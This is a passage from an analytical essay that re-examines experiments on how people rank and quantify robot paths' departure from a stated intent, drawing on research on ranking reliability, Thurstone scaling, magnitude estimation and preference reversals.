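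The observed correlations are higher, at 0.707 for individuals and 0.91 for the averages, so people's ordering of the lower paths carries some information. The comparison understates how much, because participants didn't always find the best path. If they had placed that path as they did but ordered the others at random, the average individual correlation would have been about 0.50.

That improvement varies by map. On map 4, people's agreement with the metric was 0.86, while ordering the lower paths at random would have given 0.49. On map 1, their agreement was 0.50, while random ordering would have given 0.48, so how people ordered the lower three paths added almost nothing.

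Another check is to leave out the best path and correlate the remaining 27 average ranks with their metric ranks. The correlation falls from 0.91 to 0.77. (This happens to equal the figure for the imaginary judges above, but here random ordering would give about 0.)

Part of the fall comes from the narrower range, because correlations tend to shrink when the data cover less of the scale, even if the judges are just as accurate. If the scatter around the trend were the same at every rank, removing the top rank alone would lower the correlation to about 0.85.

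Map 1 accounts for much of the rest. Without it, the correlation is 0.94 for all four paths and 0.86 for the lower three. The map still belongs in the analysis, because a measure that people reject on one map in nine has a real problem. But the overall figure depends heavily on this one map, and nine maps are too few to say how common such cases are.

These results also provide little evidence about which measure of departure is better. Cosine similarity agreed with the margin on all but one map, so people's rankings support both measures almost equally well. The experiment had no moving enemies, so it didn't test the situation for which Shaikh and Goodrich designed the margin.

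### Ranks without distances

Shaikh and Goodrich had participants rank four paths without quantifying how far each departed from the intent. Someone who thought three paths were nearly perfect and the fourth was terrible had to use the same ranks, 1 to 4, as someone who thought the paths were evenly spaced in quality. The experiment tested whether people could order paths and, indirectly through their first choices, whether they could pick the best one.

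The third hypothesis used the size of each margin, which was calculated with the metric. Paths with larger margins tended to get worse ranks from people, with a correlation of 0.82. Because people only ranked the paths, this doesn't show that they could quantify how much larger one margin was than another.

The drop from 0.91 to 0.82 also doesn't show that people were bad at judging distances, because even a perfect judge's score would fall when the experimenter compares ranks with distances. If four paths had margins of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the correct ranks would correlate with those margins at only 0.88.

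The proposed explanation therefore concerns a task that the participants never did. Their rankings support a narrower claim, that people agree with the metric more about the best path than about the order of the rest. Errors in the order suggest that people's sense of the distances is imperfect, or doesn't match the metric, but they don't show how large the discrepancy is. A tiny error is enough to swap two paths with nearly the same margin. The paper doesn't list the margins for each map, so a reader can't check whether people mainly swapped paths with similar margins.

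### Choosing a trade-off

In an earlier experiment, people acted on a stated intent instead of ranking paths. Shaikh and Goodrich recruited 24 people in 2017, all but one of them university students, to test the Adverb Palette and three other on-screen interfaces. Each participant read a mission, such as a commander's request for a path that was both quick and safe. They then used the interface to set a trade-off between the objectives and typed the number of the path it highlighted.

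Two of the other interfaces also let participants set a trade-off, one with sliders and one with a coloured triangle called the prism. In the fourth, called waypoints, they drew their own route on the map.

People reached at least 90 percent accuracy with the palette, the sliders and the prism, and the differences between these three weren't significant. They were significantly less accurate when they drew their own route. Shaikh and Goodrich didn't find this surprising, since drawing required participants to plan a path as well as balance the objectives.

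"Accuracy" here is the cosine similarity between the trade-off a participant set and the one the researchers intended, not the share of people who chose the right path. Even loose matches score high on this measure. If a mission called for half speed and half safety, a participant who set 70 percent speed and 30 percent safety would score 93 percent. The interfaces started with a path that gave all three objectives equal weight, and leaving that mixture unchanged would score 82 percent on the same mission. The result shows that people can turn a sentence into roughly the mixture its author had in mind, which is closer to picking a path than to quantifying how far one departs from the stated intent.

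The participants also rated their own performance, without feedback on their answers. They rated it significantly lower on the harder tasks, which had more obstacles and usually more objectives to balance. Their measured accuracy showed no overall difference between easy and hard tasks, although the effect of difficulty varied between interfaces. Their self-ratings therefore didn't track their measured accuracy, but the ratings covered the whole task and may partly reflect the extra effort.

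### Deciding when to switch paths

Shaikh and Goodrich's 2019 study of replanning was closer to how a measure of departure would be used in practice. They showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers nine still images of a simulated robot that had stopped to ask for advice. Each image showed the robot's current path and a newly computed alternative.

The robot had stopped in three of the images because a set time had passed, in three because its path no longer matched the intent, and in three because the new path went around the obstacles differently. For every image, participants rated how satisfied they were that the robot had asked and how likely they were to recommend the new path, both on a scale from 1 (extremely satisfied or likely) to 5 (extremely dissatisfied or unlikely).

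| Reason for the prompt | Published average | Average of the six entries in the paper's table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Mismatch with the intent | 1.82 | 2.01 |
| Detour around obstacles | 1.81 | 1.81 |

The published average for mismatch prompts doesn't agree with the paper's own entries. The entries are probably right, because they agree with the significance test on satisfaction. Correcting the average doesn't change the main finding that people liked prompts about a mismatch or a detour significantly better than prompts at regular intervals. But mismatch and detour prompts no longer appear to have scored almost exactly the same.

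For the mismatch prompts, the average answer about switching ranged from 1.34 on one image to 2.54 on another. People may have been more willing to switch when the departure was larger, but the paper doesn't report the cosine similarity for each image, so its results can't confirm this. The answers also depended on how good the alternative looked. A participant could reject the new path because the current one was still acceptable or because the new one was no better.

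In their 2020 paper, Shaikh and Goodrich called for research on individual differences, on intents with four or more objectives, and on whether the margin's alarms match people's expectations when the world changes. Web searches turn up no replication of the ranking experiment, though one may exist. In a later experiment with a similar format, reported in *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (2023), people watched four robot trajectories in one video and ranked the robots by how they thought robots should move. The participants had no stated intent to compare the trajectories with, so their rankings show preferences and can't reveal errors in judging departure from an intent.

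## Why might people agree on the best path and not on the order of the rest?

In the path-ranking experiment, participants' rankings matched the intent threshold margin more closely on the best path than on the worst. Shaikh and Goodrich suggested that people may find it easier to recognise the best match than to judge how far a path departs from the intent. This is one of at least five possible explanations, each of which predicts slightly different rankings.

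| Explanation | What it assumes | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imprecision | People judge a path less precisely the farther it is from the intent | Lower paths drift towards the middle of the order, but most people still order each pair correctly |
| Crowding | The lower paths are closer to each other than the best path is to the second | The same drift, with most swaps between paths that have similar margins |
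| Metric error | The metric puts the lower paths in the wrong order | Most people reverse the metric's order in the same way |
| Different readings | People read the words, or weigh the objectives, differently from the researchers | More disagreement when an instruction combines two objectives |
| End effects | An error about a path at either end of the order can only move it inwards | The best and worst paths drift inwards by the same amount |

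### The worst path drifts farther than the best

A path's average rank is 1 plus the average number of paths that participants put ahead of it. On average, they put 0.25 paths ahead of the metric's best path and 0.63 paths behind its worst.

End effects alone would make these two numbers equal. If four paths are evenly spaced and people make errors of the same typical size about each, they are as likely to swap the first and second paths as the third and fourth, and as likely to swap the first and third as the second and fourth. This is true for any shape of error distribution, because the difference between two independent errors of the same kind is equally likely to favour either path.

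Map 1 inflates the 0.63. Without map 1, the worst path still drifts by 0.53 places and the best by 0.25, so end effects could explain about half of the drift at the bottom of the order. The remaining drift varies a lot between maps. On maps 2 and 4, people placed the worst path slightly more accurately than the best, while on map 7 the worst path drifted 0.85 places more than the best. A t-test on the eight maps gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the asymmetry is probably real, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

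### Map 1 needs its own explanation

On map 1, where the instruction combined speed and stealth, the group gave its worst average rank, 3.70, to the path that the metric ranked third. The path that the metric ranked fourth did much better with the group, averaging 2.55.

An average rank of 3.70 means that people put an average of 2.70 paths ahead of the metric's third path. The metric's top two can account for at most 2 of these, so at least 70 percent of participants (33 of the 47) must have put the metric's last path ahead of its third. Imprecise but unbiased judges would order any pair correctly at least half the time, so imprecision, crowding and end effects can't explain this reversal.

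The margin may have ranked the path too low, but cosine similarity probably has the same fault. It also ranks this path last, because the two measures' rankings differed on only one map, and there only in the order of the second and third paths. Both measures can underrate a path that does very well on one objective and fails on the other. Suppose the intent is 0.5 for stealth and 0.5 for speed, and two paths have payoffs of [0.1, 0.6] and [0, 1]. The first path ranks higher on both the margin (0.8 against 1.0, where lower is better) and cosine similarity (0.81 against 0.71). Someone who adds up the payoffs would prefer the second path, which totals 1.0 against 0.7.

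Participants may also have disagreed with each other about the path that the metric ranks last. If everyone had ordered the other three paths as the metric does and placed this one at random, the four average ranks would have been 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 2.5. The actual averages were 1.30, 2.45, 3.70 and 2.55. A fast but exposed path could cause such a split, with some people ranking it near the top and others near the bottom. The paper doesn't give the payoffs or individual rankings for map 1, so a reader can't tell whether this happened.

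A simpler possibility is a labelling error. Swapping the averages for the third and fourth paths would make map 1 look much like the other maps, though nothing else in the paper suggests such an error.

### Weighing can't explain the maps with one objective

Five of the nine maps had a single objective, so the task gave participants no competing objectives to weigh. They still ranked the worst path on those maps less accurately than the best, misplacing it by 0.56 places compared with 0.20. On the three maps with two objectives, leaving out map 1, the worst path was off by 0.49 places and the best by 0.32.

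Two of the maps where the group reversed a pair of paths, maps 7 and 8, also had a single objective, so weighing objectives against each other can't explain those reversals. They need little explanation, though, because neither is statistically significant. Added up over all 47 people, the ranks of the two paths differ by 12 places on map 7 and by one place on map 8.

People can still interpret a single word, such as "stealthily", differently. Participants may also care about objectives that the instruction leaves out. Shaikh and Goodrich took every path from the Pareto set, so even the slowest path on a map beats each of the others on stealth or safety. A participant told to "go quickly" might move that path up a place because it looks sensible in other respects. This would shift the worst path toward the middle of the ranking more than it would shift the best, as happened in the experiment.

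People can also interpret the stated intent differently and still choose the same best path, just as different formulas for departure can agree that a near-exact match is closest but rank the other paths differently.

### Rankings can't separate imprecision from crowding

On the remaining eight maps, imprecision and crowding both fit the averages well. A model of how people make errors shows why. Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2013), in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, analysed rankings by assuming that a person perceives each option's value with a random error from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The error can be larger for some options than for others. The chance that someone puts two options in the right order is then

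Φ(gap / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where the gap is the true difference between the two options, σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of the errors, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

How often people put two paths in the right order depends only on the ratio of the gap between the paths to the size of people's errors. Two paths 2 units apart, with typical errors of 1 unit each, come out in the right order 92 percent of the time, and so do two paths 4 units apart with typical errors of 2 units each. So we can't tell from a ranking whether people confuse two paths because the paths are close or because people judge them inaccurately.

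The table below compares the averages for maps 2 to 9 with the formula's results under each explanation. For crowding, the paths are 0, 1.4, 2.1 and 2.7 units from the intent, and the typical error is 1 for every path. For imprecision, the paths are evenly spaced at 0, 1, 2 and 3 units, but the typical error grows with distance and is 0.3, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.8 respectively.

| | Metric rank 1 | Metric rank 2 | Metric rank 3 | Metric rank 4 |
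| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed average rank | 1.25 | 2.31 | 2.96 | 3.47 |
| Crowding | 1.26 | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.46 |
| Imprecision | 1.24 | 2.29 | 3.00 | 3.47 |

Both versions come within 0.04 of every observed average. Crowding is a real possibility because Shaikh and Goodrich chose the middle paths by their rank in the metric's order and didn't space them by distance. A new experiment could avoid this by using evenly spaced paths.

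### What surveys of consumer choice found

Economists and marketing researchers have long asked whether people rank their lower choices less reliably than their top ones. Unlike the path experiment, their surveys describe each option by attributes such as price, and a model can use these to estimate how close two options are. In principle, this lets researchers separate imprecision from crowding.

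The usual tool is the rank-ordered logit model. It assumes that each option has a systematic value V plus a random error, and that people rank the options by the total. If the errors follow a particular skewed distribution, called the type I extreme value distribution, the chance that someone ranks option j first is

e^Vⱼ / (the sum of e^V over all the options)

The model then removes that option and applies the same formula to the rest. With values of 2, 1 and 0, the best option comes first with probability 0.67, and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73. The probability of the full correct order is the product of the two, 0.49. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* (Allison and Christakis, 1994) explains that economists and marketing researchers developed this model independently, and that the marketing researchers called it the "exploded" logit. The name fits because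 the model breaks one ranking of four options into three separate choices.

Researchers use the model to estimate coefficients, which show how much each attribute adds to an option's value. The coefficients are measured relative to the size of people's errors, so if the errors doubled, the estimates would halve. Researchers can therefore test reliability by estimating the coefficients from first choices only, then adding the second choices, then the third. If people judge all the ranks in the same way, the estimates should stay about the same.

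In practice, the coefficients often shrink at lower ranks. Chapman and Staelin (1982), in *Exploiting Rank Ordered Choice Set Data within the Stochastic Utility Model*, found that lower ranks tended to be noisier. They advised using only the first few ranks, after testing whether those ranks gave similar coefficients. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, found that the coefficients fell steadily when people ranked eight options. They added a scale factor for each rank to the model so that the errors could grow down the list.

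Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi, in *Analysis of the reliability of preference ranking data* (1992), also found that coefficients shrank as they added lower ranks, except the constants for each option's overall appeal, which could increase or decrease.

Researchers commonly blamed the mental effort of ranking. On this view, people know what they like best and become less sure as they work down the list. Shaikh and Goodrich suggested something very similar about paths.

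### The same symptom without any unreliable judges

Yan and Yoo (2014) showed in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* that the coefficients can shrink even when everyone's rankings are perfectly consistent, if the model assumes the wrong distribution of errors.

Their main example has three options, with values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0 in convenient units. Each person adds one error to the value of each option, and each error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. They then rank the totals without further mistakes, so they know their third choice exactly as well as their first.

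Out of every 96 such people, 64 rank option 1 first, 25 rank option 2 first and 7 rank option 3 first. The logit model can match these shares exactly. It sets option 3's value to 0, so its estimate for option 1 is the natural logarithm of 64/7, or 2.213, and its estimate for option 2 is the logarithm of 25/7, or 1.273. (In the model's units, the true values are 2.221 and 1.111.)

The problem starts with the second choices. The table below compares the second choices that the model predicts from these people's first choices with the ones they actually make.

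| First choice | People out of 96 | Comparison for second place | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option 1 | 64 | Option 2 beats option 3 | 78% | 69% |
| Option 2 | 25 | Option 1 beats option 3 | 90% | 80% |
| Option 3 | 7 | Option 1 beats option 2 | 72% | 71% |

The better option is ranked second less often than the model predicts, so the second choices look noisier. When Yan and Yoo fitted the model to the full rankings, the estimates fell from 2.213 to 1.845 for option 1 and from 1.273 to 0.882 for option 2. A researcher who didn't know how people had made these choices would probably conclude that they were less certain about second place than first.

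Part of the gap comes from a selection effect. Option 2 competes for second place only when it hasn't come first, which rules out many of the cases where it had a very favourable error. If everyone compared only options 2 and 3, option 2 would win 72 percent of the time, but among people who rank option 1 first, it wins 69 percent of the time. With extreme value errors, knowing the first choice wouldn't change these odds, and the logit model relies on this when it treats the ranking as a series of separate choices. The rest of the gap arises because the model assumes the wrong shape for the errors when it converts first choices into values.

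Yan and Yoo then simulated thousands of surveys. With the right error distribution, a standard test of consistency across ranks gave a false alarm about 5 percent of the time, as it should. With the evenly spread errors from the example, false alarms became more common as surveys grew, rising from 22 percent of surveys with 100 people to 79 percent of surveys with 500.

They also simulated people ranking five options with normally distributed errors. When they fitted Hausman and Ruud's extended model to surveys of 500 simulated people, the scale factor averaged 0.82 at the second rank, 0.71 at the third and 0.63 at the fourth, where 1 would mean no loss of precision. This decline looks like growing uncertainty, although the simulated people were no less certain about their lower ranks.

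This is a strong objection to the older evidence, but it doesn't show that real people judge all ranks equally well. Both causes could be present in the same survey. Yan and Yoo recommended methods that don't assume a particular error distribution, and these methods could separate the two causes.

The objection doesn't apply to the comparison of the best and worst paths. That comparison uses average ranks, which depend only on how often people put one path ahead of another, and end effects are symmetric however the errors are distributed. Something other than end effects, possibly crowding, must have made the worst path drift farther.

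### How much of the loss remains with a better model

Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, replaced the logit model with a rank-ordered probit, which assumes normal errors and accounts for what the higher choices reveal about the lower ones. In simulations with eight options, the probit's coefficients shrank much less than the logit's when the errors were normal, logistic or evenly spread. When the errors followed the extreme value distribution, the logit's coefficients were stable and the probit's grew with each added rank, so the probit is biased in that case.

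Nair and colleagues then compared the models on two real surveys. In one, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. The logit model showed a statistically significant loss of precision at three of the lower ranks, while the probit showed no significant loss. Nair and colleagues took this as very strong evidence that the logit's errors caused the loss. That seems too confident, because the probit's estimates still pointed towards a loss that grew at lower ranks, and a survey of 91 people may have been too small to detect it.

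The other survey had 903 valid responses from operators of public light buses in Hong Kong, who ranked four hypothetical buses that differed in fuel, price, range and other features. The loss of precision was much smaller under the probit than under the logit, but still significant. This survey is more informative for the path experiment because it was larger and had four options. It suggests that people rank their lower choices somewhat less precisely, and that the older studies overstated the effect.

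However, ranking buses has no correct answer, and buyers may rank the lower options inconsistently because they hardly care which of two rejected buses is worse. Participants in the path experiment judged paths against an instruction, so tasks with a correct answer are a closer comparison.

### Dots, puzzles and sushi

Mao and colleagues used their model with normal errors to look for such patterns in three sets of rankings. In one set, from a Japanese survey, 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi and agreed most about the two ends of the list. They estimated that 69 percent of people would rank the favourite, fatty tuna, above ordinary tuna, which came second, but only 55 percent would rank ordinary tuna above shrimp, which came third. The least popular kind, cucumber roll, was also clearly separated from the rest.

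The other two sets had correct answers. They came from experiments on Mechanical Turk that Mao, Procaccia and Chen describe in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*. In one task, people ranked four pictures by the number of dots, which were too many to count by hand. The smallest number was always 200, and the others rose in equal steps of 3, 5, 7 or 9, according to PrefLib's *Mechanical Turk Dots*, an entry in an online library of ranking data. The researchers made 40 groups of four pictures for each step size, and about 20 people ranked each group.

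With the larger steps, people ordered neighbouring pictures about equally well throughout the list. With steps of 3 dots, their accuracy fell in the middle of the list, and they were more certain about the pictures with the fewest and most dots. End effects can't explain this, because they change a picture's average rank without changing how often people order two neighbours correctly.

The sushi and dot rankings show that people can be reliable at both ends of a list and unsure in the middle. The picture at the bottom was not the hardest to place, as it should have been if people always ranked lower options less reliably. Maps 2 and 4 in the path experiment seem to show a similar pattern, with the worst path's average rank at 3.81 on Map 2 and 3.83 on Map 4.

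The puzzle task gave a different result. People ranked four sliding puzzles, each a 3-by-3 board with eight numbered tiles and an empty space, by how few moves it would take to solve them. The distances from the solution were evenly spaced, for example 7, 10, 13 and 16 moves. At every level of difficulty, people ordered the two puzzles nearest the solution most accurately, and their accuracy fell steadily for pairs farther away.

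The researchers had fixed the spacing between the true distances, so crowding can't explain this decline. The difference between 7 and 10 moves may look larger than that between 13 and 16, since 10 is 43 percent more than 7 and 16 is only 23 percent more than 13. The dot rankings support this idea. A step of 3 dots is about 1.5 percent of the total wherever it falls, and accuracy didn't decline steadily from one end of those rankings to the other.

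Judging how far a path departs from an intent is more like ranking puzzles than ranking dots, because paths and puzzles are both judged by their distance from a target. If people judge paths as they judge puzzles, they will confuse two poor paths more often than two good ones, even when both pairs differ by the same amount. The puzzle comparison therefore makes imprecision a more plausible explanation for maps 2 to 9 than it would be from the path data alone. But the puzzles may exaggerate the effect, because people have to work through many moves in their heads to compare two puzzles that are far from the target, whereas they can see a path's length and its exposure to enemies on the map.

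## Can people put a number on how far something falls short?

Numbers could show how large the gaps between paths are, which a ranking leaves out. Psychologists have studied for about a century how people produce such numbers, mostly with lights, sounds, prices and moral judgements. People do fairly well when they can compare an item with something else. Their numbers are much less dependable when they judge an item alone, or when an experimenter compares one person's numbers with another's.

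### Distances from confusions

An experimenter can estimate distances without asking anyone for a number. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people who compare the same two things repeatedly don't always give the same answer. He supposed that each item produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next. The farther apart two items are, the less their impressions overlap and the less often people reverse them. In symbols,

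S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the items' positions on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are how much the impressions vary, and r is the correlation between the variations. The share of judgements that put item 1 ahead determines x₁₂, through the normal distribution. The formula that Mao and colleagues applied to rankings is the same law with r set to 0, solved for the share instead of the distance.

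In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, all the impressions vary equally and independently. If σ is the unit of measurement, the distance is 1.4142 × x₁₂.

Suppose judges compare three paths in pairs against the instruction "go stealthily". The top path beats the bottom path in 76 percent of judgements, and the bottom path beats the middle path in 92 percent. Those shares correspond to x values of 0.71 and 1.41, so the distances are 1 and 2 units, although no judge gave a number.

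The law also predicts that the remaining pair, the top and middle paths, should be 3 units apart, so the top path should win 98 percent of the time. If it won only 85 percent, at least one assumption would be wrong. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called his unit "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the law still allows such checks.

The method works only if people make mistakes or at least disagree. On map 8 of the path-ranking experiment, all 47 participants put the best path first, which under Case V is consistent with any gap of about 2.2 units or more. Nearly unanimous results also give imprecise distances. By Thurstone's error formula, a distance based on a 99 percent share is about three times as uncertain as one based on a 55 percent share and the same number of judgements. Someone deciding when to stop a robot often cares about the gap between an acceptable path and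 a terrible one, which hardly anyone would confuse. An experimenter could still measure that gap by adding intermediate paths and summing the smaller gaps.

Like a ranking, Case V can't show whether people confuse two items because the items are close or because their impressions are imprecise. In an example from Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, people tell specimen B from A 71 percent of the time, and C from B just as often. Yet the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B, because impressions vary more for the later specimens. A fuller version of the law estimates the variation for each item. With four items, it has six unknowns and six pairs to estimate them from, so no pairs are left over to check the result. An experimenter who wanted to separate the two explanations for people's errors about the lower paths would therefore need at least five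 paths on a map.

It is also hard to say whose distances these are. Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that the law ideally describes one observer who judges every pair several hundred times, but a robot's operator would soon remember their previous answers. Thurstone extended the law to groups whose members judge each pair once, provided that the group isn't "split in some curious way". Participants may have split like this over map 1.

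Finally, the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the law gives the gaps between paths but not the distance of any path from the intent. Including a path that meets the intent exactly would give the scale a meaningful zero.

### Asking for the number directly

Stevens, who proposed the distinction between ordinal, interval and ratio scales, also developed a direct method called magnitude estimation. The experimenter presents a standard, such as a sound, and assigns it a number called the modulus. If the modulus is 5, a sound that seems twice as loud should get a 10.

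Stevens found that people's average answers followed a power function, growing in proportion to the physical intensity raised to some exponent. The exponent was about a third for brightness, so a light had to be about eight times as intense to look twice as bright. It was close to 1 for line length, so people should be able to say roughly how much longer one path on a map is than another. This is the simplest way to quantify a departure from "go quickly".

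Some experimenters leave out the modulus and let people choose their own. In a typical case described in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), one observer might give two stimuli 200 and 500, while another gives them 10 and 25. Both judge the second stimulus to be two and a half times as strong as the first. But if the first observer had judged only the weaker stimulus and the second only the stronger, their numbers would be 200 and 25, and an experimenter who compared them would get the order backwards.

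Magnitude estimates also disagree with ratings on a bounded scale, such as 0 to 6. When people judge the same stimuli both ways, plotting one set of answers against the other usually gives a curve, so equal steps on one scale are unequal steps on the other. Psychologists have argued for decades about which scale, if either, has the right spacing. Someone validating a measure of departure could therefore find that both methods rank departures in the same order, but still not know how far apart those departures are.

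### Judging one thing at a time

An absolute identification task gives people no modulus to compare with. Participants learn a label for each of several tones or lines, then hear or see one at a time and name it. George Miller reviewed such experiments in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Listeners almost never confused two or three tones of different pitch, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. Adding tones beyond that barely increased the information in their answers, which levelled off at the equivalent of about six tones identified without error.

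The same people can easily tell two of the stimuli apart when they compare them directly. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, called identification "surprisingly poor" by comparison. They proposed that people judge how the current item differs from the one before, then work out a label from that difference and the feedback on the previous trial, rather than from a lasting memory of absolute sizes. *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, by the same researchers, also found that the preceding items strongly affected how people sorted simple stimuli into categories.

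The psychologist Donald Laming went further, arguing that all judgement is comparison and that the comparisons are little better than rankings. On his view, a person who rates a path's departure at 60 may be reporting little more than that it looked worse than the last one.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, accepted that the model predicts most of the classic findings, but objected that it doesn't predict how long people take to answer. They had also found that people were more accurate after a large jump between items, which the model could reproduce only by getting other effects wrong. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model predicts both the jump effect and the other effects when its parameters are estimated from individual trials, though it underestimates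 the jump effect. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* later reported two experiments that again produced evidence against relative judgement. Both sides accept that people identify single items poorly, but they disagree about the cause.

The limit may be higher for paths. Miller noted that people can identify more items when the items vary in several ways at once, and paths vary in length, exposure and clearance. A map also shows obstacles and distances that a judge can compare a path against. But a rating of departure combines all these features into one number, and people may be able to use only a handful of the 101 levels on a scale from 0 to 100 consistently.

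### Picking and quantifying can use different weights

People may also weigh the objectives differently when they quantify than when they pick. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic tested this in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). In one problem, participants considered two programmes to reduce Israel's road deaths, then about 600 a year.

| Programme | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year |
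| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

When people chose between the programmes, 67 percent chose X. Other participants did a matching task, in which they filled in one missing number out of the four to make the programmes equally attractive. If the missing number was the cost of X, someone who would prefer X at $55 million should have named a higher figure. Only 4 percent of answers in the matching task implied a preference for X.

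X costs $43 million more and saves 70 more lives, or about $614,000 for each additional life saved. Most people who chose were willing to pay that, while nearly everyone who matched named a lower price. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the more important attribute counts for more when people choose than when they match. They called this the prominence effect.

An operator could be inconsistent about paths in the same way. Suppose stealth matters most, and one path has 10 metres less in enemy view than another but is 60 metres longer. The operator may pick the stealthier path, then say that avoiding 10 metres of exposure is worth a detour of only 40 metres, which implies that the other path was closer to the intent. Judging distances more carefully wouldn't remove this conflict, because the operator weighs exposure against length differently when choosing a path than when saying how long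 a detour is acceptable.

This is only an analogy, since nobody told the participants in the road-safety problem how much a life was worth. Ordinary instructions such as "quickly, but above all stealthily" leave plenty of room for the effect, though an instruction that gives exact weights might leave less.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also disputed Tversky and colleagues' explanation. They had people judge simple gambles either by rating their attractiveness or by naming a buying price. People preferred different gambles when they gave ratings than when they gave prices, but the pattern didn't fit Tversky and colleagues' theory. Mellers and colleagues proposed instead that people use a different process to combine the information for each kind of answer.

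They also varied whether people saw mostly poor gambles or mostly good ones. This changed the spacing of people's numerical judgements but hardly affected their order. The result fits Shaikh and Goodrich's suggestion that judging a difference is harder than judging which option is best. It also suggests that an experimenter could change people's estimates of departure by including more bad paths, while hardly changing how they rank the original paths.

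### Figures that mean little on their own

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people the same question and varied only whether they saw the options together. In one study, 116 students said how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller, intact dictionary tended to offer more.

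Hsee attributed the reversal to how easily people can evaluate each attribute on its own. Most students had no idea whether 10,000 entries was a lot, but everyone knew that a torn cover was bad. Seeing the two dictionaries together let students judge the number of entries by comparison.

The evidence that the separate offers for the dictionaries differed was weak (p = 0.1), so a later study, in which Hsee made an attribute easier to evaluate, supports the explanation better. He asked 202 students about two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003 percent, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01 percent. Students who saw both players offered more for the one with less distortion, but among students who saw only one, the player that held more discs got higher offers. Hsee then told other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002 percent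 (best) to 0.012 percent (worst). With this information, the player with less distortion got higher offers whether students saw both players or only one.

Knowing the range lets people do roughly what the payoff formula does for paths. On a scale from 0 for the worst player to 1 for the best, distortions of 0.003 and 0.01 percent become 0.9 and 0.2. People probably also need a range to rate "fifteen metres in enemy view". A judge who sees a single path may not know whether 15 metres is a lot, and may instead judge the path by something obvious, such as whether it ever enters an enemy's range. The drawback of supplying the range is that people's ratings would then depend on which other paths are available, just as payoffs do.

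Preferences for dictionaries have no correct answer, but Hsee (1998) found a reversal that is hard to defend as a matter of taste. People judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favourably than a set with those 24 dishes plus 7 more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw the sets separately.

A 1999 review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues covers many reversals of this kind. In a later paper, *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people's preferences between risky and safer gambles depended on whether they saw the gambles separately or together, both when choosing and when pricing. Some differences between picking and quantifying may therefore arise because people usually pick from several options but often price them one at a time. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third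 option changed the reversal, so results from pairs may not apply directly to a map with four paths.

### Agreement on outrage, disagreement on dollars

When American juries award punitive damages, they have to express a moral judgement as a sum of money. These damages punish the defendant and are added to compensation for the harm. Critics have long complained that the sums are unpredictable. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, looked for the source of this variation. Their companion report, *Assessing Punitive Damages*, describes the same experiment in less technical terms.

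The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read 10 short cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury, drawn from 28 versions that differed in the size of the company and sometimes in the harm. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how severely the company deserved punishment, both from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars.

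To estimate how well juries would agree, the researchers drew 12 answers at random for each case and took the median as the jury's verdict. They repeated this with new random juries, then correlated the two sets of 28 verdicts.

| Question | Correlation between sets of 12-person juries | Correlation between sets of 30-person juries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
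| Damages in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In one case against a large company, the median award was $1 million, but the 95 percent range of simulated verdicts was $175,000 to $12.5 million. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this spread to "scaling without a modulus". Zero dollars has a clear meaning, but the scale has no upper limit and no set amount for moderate or severe punishment, so each juror has to invent a reference point.

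The most surprising result is that punishment ratings from 12 people predicted the whole sample's median dollar awards better than dollar awards from 12 people did, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.69. Punishment ratings converted into dollars, using a formula fitted to the full sample, were more accurate than the dollar juries' own awards in 25 of the 28 cases. In the median case, the dollar juries' error was more than twice as large. People's dollar figures reflected a widely shared judgement, but differences in how they used the dollar scale obscured it.

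The design makes the dollar scale look worse than it would for a single judge. The researchers drew a new jury for every case, so differences in people's reference points added noise to every comparison. If one person always awards ten times as much as another, their awards are still perfectly correlated across cases. An operator who supervises one robot could therefore use their own scale, as long as the robot's software learned at which number the operator wants it to stop and ask.

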